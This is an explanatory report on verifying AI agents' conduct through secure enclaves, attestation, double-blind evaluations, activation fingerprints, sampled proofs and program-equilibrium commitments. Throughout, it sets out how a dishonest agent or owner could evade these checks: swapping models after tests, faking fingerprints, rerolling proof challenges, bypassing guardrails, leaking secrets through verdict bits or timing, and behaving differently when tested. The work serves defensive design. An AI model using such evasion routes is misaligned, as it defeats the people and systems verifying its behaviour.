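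Such a certificate supports a claim about B's conduct rather than its values. The claim covers every action that has a certificate, including high-stakes ones, and holds just as well if B recognises tests or is waiting for a chance to cheat. But A must say in advance exactly what it wants to forbid. Gabbay calls the difference between the formal policy and what people need from it the "specification gap", and says that cryptography cannot close it.

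B can prove that it followed A's policy and still act against A's interests. A limit of 1 unit per payment allows a hundred payments of 1 unit, unless the policy also limits the total. If A sends B to buy something for at most 10 units, B can prove that it paid 9.9 even if the seller is an accomplice and the goods are worth 3. A can add rules as it thinks of them, but to rule out every bad purchase, it would have to define a good one, and it may have hired B because it could not do that.

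## Evaluation inside secure hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, B runs the model out of A's sight and then proves what it did. Alternatively, A and B could send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into and have it run the test. A secure enclave comes close to this. It runs a model at almost normal speed and can apply any test that a program can carry out, including tests that read the weights. But both agents have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever houses the server.

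### How an enclave works

The owner of an ordinary cloud server can read all of its customers' memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers. An enclave removes this access. In newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclave is a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the processor stops the hypervisor from reading or changing the enclave's memory. Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to the GPU, which large models need to run at a useful speed.

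Someone with physical access to the server could still read the memory chips directly, so the processor encrypts what the enclave writes to them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key.

A needs to know what the program inside the enclave will do with its questions, and encryption doesn't show this. The processor therefore measures the software by recording a hash of each layer as it loads. The firmware loads first, then the operating system, then the application, and each layer measures the next before handing over control. If B altered one character of the application, the measurement would change.

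Remote attestation is a signed report of these measurements. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the checks that the recipient should make. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match the software the recipient expects, and the report must contain a random number that the recipient has just sent, so that an old report can't be reused. The report also includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. If A encrypts its questions with that key, only the enclave described in the report should be able to decrypt them.

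A still has to know what software a measurement stands for. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, A can build it, hash the result and compare the hash with the measurement. A must also read the code, because a program that matches its measurement could still let an administrator log in remotely and change it later.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose A has 300 secret questions, and the predicate is that B's model answers at least 297 of them acceptably. An evaluation could run like this:

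1. A and B agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the questions, scores the answers, outputs "pass" or "fail" and erases everything else. Both read its source code.
2. One of them rents a server and starts the program in an enclave. In the design of Trask and colleagues, this gives the renter no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each agent asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
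4. B encrypts its weights for the enclave and sends them. A does the same with its questions and scoring rules.
5. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
6. The enclave signs a report that links the hashes to the verdict, sends it to both agents and shuts down.

The measurement in step 3 covers only the software present at the start, so A needs the hashes from step 5 to know which weights passed. B can commit cryptographically to its weights beforehand, and the program can then check that the weights it receives match. These checks don't show whether B uses the same weights when it acts later.

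A secure enclave hides the questions from B's owner, which a zero-knowledge proof of B's answers does not do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside evaluation protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly. Luck and colleagues' rule that A can use each set of questions only once applies less strictly here, because the owner never reads them. B reads them and may well recognise them as a test, but the enclave erases whatever B wrote.

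Both agents may also want to hide code, such as A's scoring method or the program that runs B's model. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code. An automatic check then confirms that the redacted parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This stops hidden code from copying A's questions to B's owner, or B's weights to A, over the network. A's hidden code could still encode a secret in the verdict, so the agents must also restrict what the verdict can contain.

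### Speed, and the trials so far

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an early working system with three steps. First, an enclave optionally compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and certifies that the small model came from the large one. Second, an enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed result in a public log. Third, an enclave runs the model for users and attaches evidence to each reply that the reply came from the model with that audit result.

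The experiment ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summarising and toxic chat. It got 51.4% of the exam questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the toxic chat prompts, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model.

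The system generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (Schnabl and colleagues highlight a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, relative to the GPU.) The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores without one generated only 2.04 tokens per second.

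Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this slowdown. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an H100 with and without the enclave's protection. Each sample took 0.0535 seconds with it and 0.0530 without, a difference of about 1%. The slowdown was 18% for BERT, a much smaller language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

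Proving A's 300-question test took Sable about 5.3 hours. Running the model on the same tokens should take six to eight minutes, and a 7% slowdown in the enclave would add about half a minute. The enclave can also run the model in its usual floating-point arithmetic, so B doesn't need an integer version.

Rajore and colleagues also tested secure multiparty computation, which hides both the weights and the questions without trusted hardware. Each sample took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as with the unprotected model, and required the two servers to exchange about 39 gigabytes. A's 300 questions would take about an hour and 11.6 terabytes of traffic, even if each were only 100 tokens long. The efficient version also assumes that both sides follow the protocol, which two agents wary of each other could not take for granted.

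The first trials outside the laboratory protected nothing valuable. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked on a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (as AISI was then called). They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the pilot.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), and Trask and colleagues describe it in detail. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, an independent institute for AI auditing, supplied prompts about hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety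 institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues say the setup adds less than 5% to the computing time.

The model's answers left the enclave, not just a verdict, and AVERI's staff decrypted them and judged them by hand. Trask and colleagues say that computing is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort. They leave the largest models, which need many protected GPUs working together, to future work. NIST, the US federal standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

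### White-box tools on weights that nobody sees

Inside the enclave, B's weights are readable, so an agreed program can do anything with them that A could do with a copy. This is a form of the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, but A doesn't have to trust B to run the interface honestly. Attestation lets A check which program ran, and the hashes let it check which weights the program used.

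A probe for deception is an obvious candidate for use in an enclave. A can fit the probe to B's activations, run it and erase it without B's owner seeing it, so the owner can't train its next model against the probe. The probe will still raise as many false alarms and miss as many lies as it would outside the enclave.

A could also fine-tune B and observe how its behaviour changes. B had good reason to refuse this when it meant handing over a copy, but the enclave can make the copy, experiment on it and destroy it. Tlaie and Farrell list other tests that need some access to a model's internals, such as using steering vectors to push its activations in a chosen direction and observing how its behaviour changes. A zero-knowledge proof would need a separate system of equations for each test, whereas an enclave can run the researchers' existing code.

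A good investigator uses each result to choose the next experiment, but if A reads every intermediate result, each one reveals something about B. A could instead send in an automated investigator, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built, to question the model for as long as needed and report only its conclusion. B would then have to be confident that the investigator won't hide other information in that conclusion. The trials described above used only prompts and answers, so no public trial has yet shown that two organisations would accept deeper inspection on these terms.

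### How much a verdict gives away

A verdict of k bits can take 2^k values. If A receives n such verdicts, it sees one of 2^(kn) possible sequences, so it can learn at most kn bits from them, no matter how it chooses the tests.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can reveal per run |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 300 | just over 8 bits |
| One reply of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 7,800 bits |

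These limits protect the weights very well. An 8-billion-parameter model with four bits per weight contains 32 billion bits, so A would need at least 32 billion pass-or-fail runs to extract them all. Even with full replies, A would need at least 4 million.

Small secrets are much easier to steal. Suppose B's reservation price is a whole number between 1 and 1,000. A program that can question B could test whether B would accept 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts are enough to find the price, because they can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, values. A's scoring code could also ignore the answers and output one bit of a password that B has in its memory. So the agents need to agree on what the program may ask and compute, and on the size of the verdict.

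The count has to include everything A can observe. If a run can end in an error as well as a pass or a fail, it has three outcomes and can reveal up to 1.6 bits. If A can distinguish 1,000 different finishing times, the timing can reveal another 10 bits. The program should therefore report errors as failures and release every verdict at a fixed time.

Verdicts also leak information about A's questions to B. B's owner could submit a model, change how it handles a single topic, submit it again and see whether the score changed. Each score reveals up to 8 bits about the test. Limiting the number of runs therefore protects both agents.

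Both agents can enforce the limit because each new enclave has a new key, so neither can repeat the test unless the other encrypts its secrets again. But this fails if whoever holds the machine can return a running enclave to an earlier state and let it continue with different inputs. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks among the attacks a system must withstand.

### The chip maker, the code and the holder of the machine

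The reports are trustworthy only if the manufacturer's keys stay secret, because anyone who obtained them could produce a valid report for an enclave that does not exist. Users also have to trust the manufacturer's low-level firmware, whose source code is secret. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, which makes it a poor tool for targeting one of them.

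Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false verdict less likely but a leak of B's weights more likely. Suppose B has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, and A accepts a verdict only if all three agree. B then has a 0.1% chance of faking the result. If A has the same chance of breaking each enclave, it has a 27% chance of reading B's weights, because it needs to break only one.

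The code was the weak point of the 2026 trial. Google's program for running Gemini used proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to remove, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or check all of the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

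Google also owned the server. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to defeat an enclave. Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that someone who has the machine may not need the manufacturer's help. The table includes attacks on SGX, an older Intel design that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

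| Attack | Products affected | Guarantee lost | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM and WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX; Battering RAM also affects AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy of the enclave's data | Physical access |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's GPU protection | Secrecy of data and signing keys, and so the honesty of attestation | Physical access |
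| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity of the running program | Control of the server's software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Control of the server's software |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Assurance that memory is up to date; on TDX, also attestation | Brief physical access and control of the software |
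| Mior and Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy; with Mior, also integrity and attestation | Control of the server's software |

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' checks still rated as trustworthy. SecurityWeek explains that the attack also broke GPU attestation, because Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the Intel or AMD enclave beside it. With a stolen key, B could run any program on an unprotected computer, read A's questions, invent a verdict and sign a report saying the agreed test had run.

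The manufacturers do not regard this as a fault in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel and AMD responded to an earlier physical attack with software updates, but according to KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in both studies, Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that its attack works because these enclaves encrypt their memory but, to handle large workloads, were designed not to check that its contents are current.

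Companies can repair flaws that attackers exploit with only software access. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) reports that AMD says it has released updates for StackWarp. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall August 2026 and planned to send further updates to server makers in November and December. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so A can refuse to deal with a machine that lacks the latest fixes. This check would not have helped against Fabricked before its disclosure because the attack could forge the attestation report, according to Tom's Hardware.

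A can receive an accurate report from a sound enclave and still be wrong about where its questions are going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects users to enclaves. Attestation identifies the software but not the machine, and an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. If A accepts any genuine chip, one compromised machine may be enough to deceive it.

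A host can also learn something without breaking the encryption, by watching which parts of memory an enclave uses and when. In *TDXRay*, its response to a study that traced these patterns in Intel's enclaves, AMD says its own product is not meant to defend against such observation and leaves it to developers to write code that does not reveal secrets this way.

AVERI's technical protection against Google was weakest where Google had the most control. This does not mean that Google read AVERI's prompts, but two AIs with more at stake might not accept that weakness. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware for checking AI developers may have to resist tampering by attackers as capable as states. Current manufacturers do not promise this, so security depends heavily on who supplies and guards the machine.

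A can include the risk of a forged report in its original bet. Suppose one in ten dishonest agents could forge a report. Even a perfect test would then be worth only 0.6 units at even odds, and a flawed one would reach A's 25% limit sooner. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof is so unlikely to be forged that A can ignore the risk.

### An attested safety check can still fail

A could ask for evidence that a safety program supervises everything B does, instead of testing B once. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that provides evidence of this kind. A guardrail is a separate program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The developer runs a public guardrail in an enclave and loads a private agent into it. For each reply, the enclave signs a report covering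 the guardrail's code, the user's request and the reply.

Jin and colleagues tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times and altering the report and the reply a hundred times each, and the user's check detected the tampering every time. Responses took 34% longer on average with the enclave, and producing the report took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for a basic server without an enclave.

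But in a test on toxic conversations, Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, let through 89% of the safe content and 46% of the unsafe, so its approval less than doubles the odds that a reply is safe. If A starts at even odds, it needs evidence that raises the odds more than fourfold before it can trust B. A genuine report that this guardrail approved a reply would therefore not justify trusting B, even if dishonesty were as easy to recognise as toxic language.

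B's owner can also look for ways past the guardrail. A needs the guardrail's code to be public to know what the measurement stands for, but that lets the owner run the same code privately and try different wordings until a harmful reply gets through, and the report for that reply would still be valid.

The measurement also leaves out the agent, which the developer loads afterwards. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only agents that consist of written instructions, which the enclave never executes as code. In their trial, both the agent and the guardrail called language models that ran on other companies' servers. The enclave could show which services its program contacted, but A would have to trust those companies to run the models they advertised.

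Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising the result as proof of safety. Their example is a financial news agent that bypasses its guardrail and gives users false advice with a valid proof attached.

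## Showing that the checked model is the one that acts

Even if B's model has passed every test that A set, B's owner can still give the real task to another model. Companies that sell access to AI models have a financial reason to do this, because a smaller or more compressed model costs less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found 11 whose outputs did not match the official weights. Some mismatches are accidental. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug in Anthropic's own service that degraded its models' replies for weeks before the company found it.

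Most methods for catching a swap assume that the cheater wants to save computing power. The greater risk to A is an owner who runs the checked model in full but acts on a different model's decision.

### What counts as the same agent

For A's purposes, B consists of a model and its instructions, tools and memory. A hash of the weights covers only the model, and may not cover all of it. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that an agent can also store what it has learned in adapters, which are small fine-tuned add-ons that an owner can load without changing the weights file.

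Changing the instructions alone can change behaviour, as the added line did in peralice's experiment. An owner could include such a line during A's test and delete it afterwards.

Tools determine what the model's decisions can do. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials stay valid under existing schemes. Memory can also affect what the model does. If B has stored a note that A's audit is over, it may treat the next task differently, even with the same model, instructions and tools.

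Zhou proposes a certificate that names the model and includes a hash of every tool's name, version, code and permissions, so that any change to the tools voids it. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without voiding the certificate. Zhou leaves memory out because it changes with every interaction. A needs a record of all four parts as they were during the test, and evidence that each later action came from the same four parts.

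### Re-running the reply

The most direct evidence comes from repeating the computation. B hands over the input, the reply and the seed for its random choices, and someone who holds the committed weights runs the model again. But floating-point rounding makes runs differ even when B is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

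The Token-DiFR method tolerates small differences. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest. With a shared seed, the checker can reproduce the noise and measure how far the claimed token's score falls below the highest. Suppose that, after adding the noise, the checker's copy gives "refuse" 9.1 and "accept" 9.0, and B wrote "accept". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.1, but not a gap of 5.1.

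In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to four bits per weight by averaging the gaps over 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a few were hard to detect at all when the machines used for honest runs varied.

Individual words matter more to A than averages. In one simulation, a faulty program picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, and for one model the average gap could not distinguish this fault from ordinary noise. Scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps distinguished it much better. Even with these scores, B could pick either word when "accept" and "refuse" are almost equally likely.

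Re-running takes fairly little computing time, because the checker can process the finished reply in one pass, typically at three to five times the speed of writing it. But as Song objects, a customer of a private model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions. A and B would therefore need a third party they both trust, or a secure enclave that holds B's weights.

This method also suits some models better than others. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they repeated themselves. As with clean test answers, if 300 randomly sampled replies all match, we can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all replies don't match.

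### Fingerprints of internal activity

B can make the comparison more sensitive by recording some of the model's activations as it writes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses only the largest activations, because rounding mostly disturbs small values. Every 32 tokens, B stores the 128 largest values in the final layer as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker runs the model over the finished text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 do.

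Honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatches. Runs of a different model had at least 125, and runs with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67. Ong and colleagues could therefore tell honest runs from the others without error in their tests, but they warn that a minor change to the prompt or a little extra fine-tuning would be much harder to catch.

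Later methods record other evidence of which model ran. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides can compute. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) has the provider commit to the 32 most active recognisable features at each token before the checker chooses which tokens to inspect. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker inspect selected layers without re-running the model, but its design publishes the weights.

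| Method | Reported detection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Every changed model and prompt tested | 0.26 ms per token for the provider, 81 ms to check |
| Token-DiFR | Four-bit compression within 300 tokens | Nothing extra for the provider |
| Activation-DiFR | Four-bit compression within 2 tokens | 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints |
| Liu | All 17 substitutes, for models of up to 9 billion parameters | Up to 2.1% more time in batches of 32 |
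| TensorCommitments | Up to 48% more robust to tailored attacks than the best earlier method | 0.97% more time for the provider, 0.12% for the checker |

These fingerprints have a weakness that matters more to A than to an ordinary customer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and send perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore show only that the checked model processed the reply, not that it wrote the reply.

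Liu's early commitment stops a provider from using one model for customers and another for inspections. But a provider that runs both models every time can still send the substitute's reply with the real model's features. Liu estimates that this takes about as long as honest service, so it wouldn't save a company money, but it would still let an owner change the decision. Token-DiFR suits A better because the shared seed also restricts which words B can send.

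### Proofs for a sample of the layers

A full proof with every reply can rule out a changed word without showing A the weights, but even with FlashProve it takes more than 70 times as long as running the model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. Their sampled layerwise proofs, published in September 2026, have three steps:

1. B divides the model's computation into chunks, about two per layer, and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next.
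2. A picks some of the chunks at random.
3. B proves those chunks, and always the first and last, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

Llama 2 70B has 163 chunks, so A picks from 161. If b of these are false and A picks s, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − C(161 − b, s)/C(161, s), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For one false chunk, this is s/161.

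| Chunks picked | Chance of catching 1 false chunk | 8 false chunks | 80 false chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9% | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 12.4% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 24.8% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 49.7% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 121 | 75.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If B ran a different model throughout, nearly every chunk would be false, and A would need to pick only a few to catch it. But an owner could run the real model up to some layer, replace the internal values with ones that lead to the answer it wants, and run the remaining layers correctly. Only one chunk would then be false. Lim and Yong do not claim that every answer can be changed this way. If the answer that matters can be, A has to pick 121 chunks to bring the share of dishonest agents that pass below 25%, the level it can tolerate at even odds. Checking that many saves little compared with a full proof.

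Repeated audits help if B keeps cheating. If each audit checks three randomly chosen chunks, 160 audits have a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one chunk in every reply. But A may have only one task that matters, and that task gets only one audit.

A must also pick the chunks to check after B has committed. If a hash of B's commitments determines the picks, B can change a commitment and try again until the picks miss the false chunk. With three picks, this takes 1.02 attempts on average.

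On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, and proving all of them took 1,256 seconds. Proving five chunks of the 70-billion-parameter model took 21 minutes, but only after a 13.5-hour run of the model's integer version on ordinary processors. The prototype's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so B could not rely on them to keep its weights private.

A proof can cover a model's instructions as well as its weights. Song's system commits to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule along with the model, and it checks the hidden prompts in every proof instead of spot-checking them. The proof does not cover tools that run on other companies' servers.

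### Attesting the whole configuration

Attestation can cover instructions and tools with less computation, since it only has to compare hashes. Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested this in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* on simulated universities whose agents handle student records. Their system checks a requester's identity and certificate, compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, and applies rules to each database call.

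The researchers tried 14 attacks on agents built on five models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each attack had five wordings and three repeats per model, and a panel of AI judges decided whether the system had stopped it.

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% |
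| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Telling another organisation's agent to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hiding instructions in data that the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The overall figures include some values that Nguyen and Husain inferred from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before (92%, compared with 91%).

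Behaviour is a poor guide to a model's identity. The swapped model did its job normally, and the system detected it only by comparing its name with the approved one. Such comparisons don't detect hidden instructions, because an agent with the approved model, tools and prompt can still do what an attacker wrote in a document.

The perfect score against swaps gives A only limited assurance, because the check ran in the same program as the agent and relied on what the host reported. It would catch someone who tampers with B without the owner's knowledge, but an owner who controls the host could report the approved configuration while running another. Nguyen and Husain suggest secure hardware as a remedy but have not built it. The simulation also checked an agent only when a request first arrived, and did not check the agents it passed the work to. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in the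 middle of such a chain leaves everything after it unverified.

### Other code on other machines

A valid proof or attestation shows that the checked agent ran, but not what else B's owner is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats these as separate goals for a treaty between states, which would have to check the computing each state declares and also show that the state has not left any out.

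A can reduce the problem by deciding what counts as an action. If A releases money only on instructions signed inside the attested enclave, none of B's other programs can spend that money. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole data centre by recording all its traffic, but does not cover undeclared computers elsewhere. Hidden programs can still exploit anything the checked agent passes on, for example by selling A's data to a rival.

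Forum discussions suggested a more direct approach: using up B's spare computing power. Suppose B has 100 units and the agreed program needs 60. A could demand that B use the other 40 on puzzles that are slow to solve and quick to check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. The "memory exhaustion" idea in *notes on software based compute usage verification* would use up B's memory instead. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores using such puzzles, along with step-by-step tasks and large matrix multiplications, to estimate how busy an untrusted GPU is.

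The first objection is that A has to know B's total. If B really has 120 units, 20 are free. B might also have a faster way of solving the puzzles. If solving them takes 30 units instead of 40, B has 10 left, enough to run a model about a sixth the size of the checked one if computing needs grow in proportion to size. A program that only decides when to cheat could need far less.

B could also do the forbidden work elsewhere and bring in the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an open problem in which extra computation enters a monitored system disguised as training data. New weights could also arrive hidden in a video stream.

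Honest agents also have reason to refuse, because an agent that uses all its spare capacity on puzzles has none left to defend itself or do other work. The scheme's proposer could imagine it only for a short negotiation or between a lord and a vassal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the hope that useful AI work might one day replace the puzzles. Checking such work by exact repetition would require every program to give identical results, and *a system overview for near term low trust ii compute* raises the objection that this would slow honest work so much that serious projects would move to unmonitored machines.

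A could know exactly how much computing power B used and still not know what B computed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals reveal little about compliance, and that rivals need evidence about each workload as well as safeguards against hidden ones. When two agents share only a single task, A's effort is probably better spent controlling which actions count.

### When a fresh check is due

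Even an honest owner will update B. A can tell from a new hash that the weights, instructions or tools have changed, but not whether the change matters. Zhou would require a person or organisation to approve every change to the model or tools. Repeating a full test after every update could be expensive, so A needs a way to decide which updates warrant one.

Suppose A is certain that B is honest after a check, and each update has a 3% chance of making B dishonest. A's confidence after n updates is 0.97^n, which falls below the required 80% after the eighth. But A should usually recheck sooner. If its confidence is p, a perfect recheck before the next task avoids an average loss of 8(1 − p) units. This is 0.24 units after one update, 0.47 after two and 0.70 after three, so a check that reduces A's payoff by half a unit is worth running after the third. If several tasks will follow before the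 next update, it is worth running earlier.

An attestation can go out of date within seconds, because the owner can change the configuration as soon as the check ends. A should ask for a new attestation with every important action.

Memory is harder to handle because it changes with every task. B could start each task from the memory it had during the test and discard whatever it learned afterwards. This keeps the test relevant but makes B less useful as a long-term partner. B could instead keep a log in which each new entry contains a hash of the one before, so that it cannot change earlier entries undetected. Nguyen and Husain's log of this kind revealed every edited entry but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. A can detect such deletions by keeping its own copy of the latest hash.

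A would then retest B periodically with B's current memory loaded, and always before a task with higher stakes than any A has tested.

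## Commitments that depend on reading the other agent's code

When each agent could gain by cheating, A needs to know what B will do if A cooperates, and B needs to know the same about A. Game theorists have studied a direct solution, in which each agent hands its decision to a program that reads the other agent's program before acting. Each agent thus commits to behaviour that depends on the other's commitment.

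### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

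In a program game, A and B each submit a program instead of a choice. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. Cooperation becomes possible because a player who switches to a program that defects in more cases also changes the code the other program reads, which may change the other program's output. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. If B's program always defects, A cannot earn more than 1 with any program.

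### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to change. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Howard and McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s.

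CliqueBot fails if the texts differ at all. If B's programmer gives one variable a different name, both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. A and B could instead use a list of approved programs, but someone would have to think of every acceptable program in advance.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a much broader result that Tennenholtz proved with the same kind of comparison. Any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently occur in some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 1 here. For example, A's program could always cooperate with B's, while B's defects half the time. A would then get 1.5 on average and B would get 4. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, and the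 player that switched would get at most 1. Agents that read each other's code can therefore hold each other to a deal, even a very unequal one.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof yield only true statements, FairBot cannot cooperate with a program that defects against it.

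Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This is less obvious, because the condition looks like a regress that no finite proof could settle. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would run out and the program would defect.

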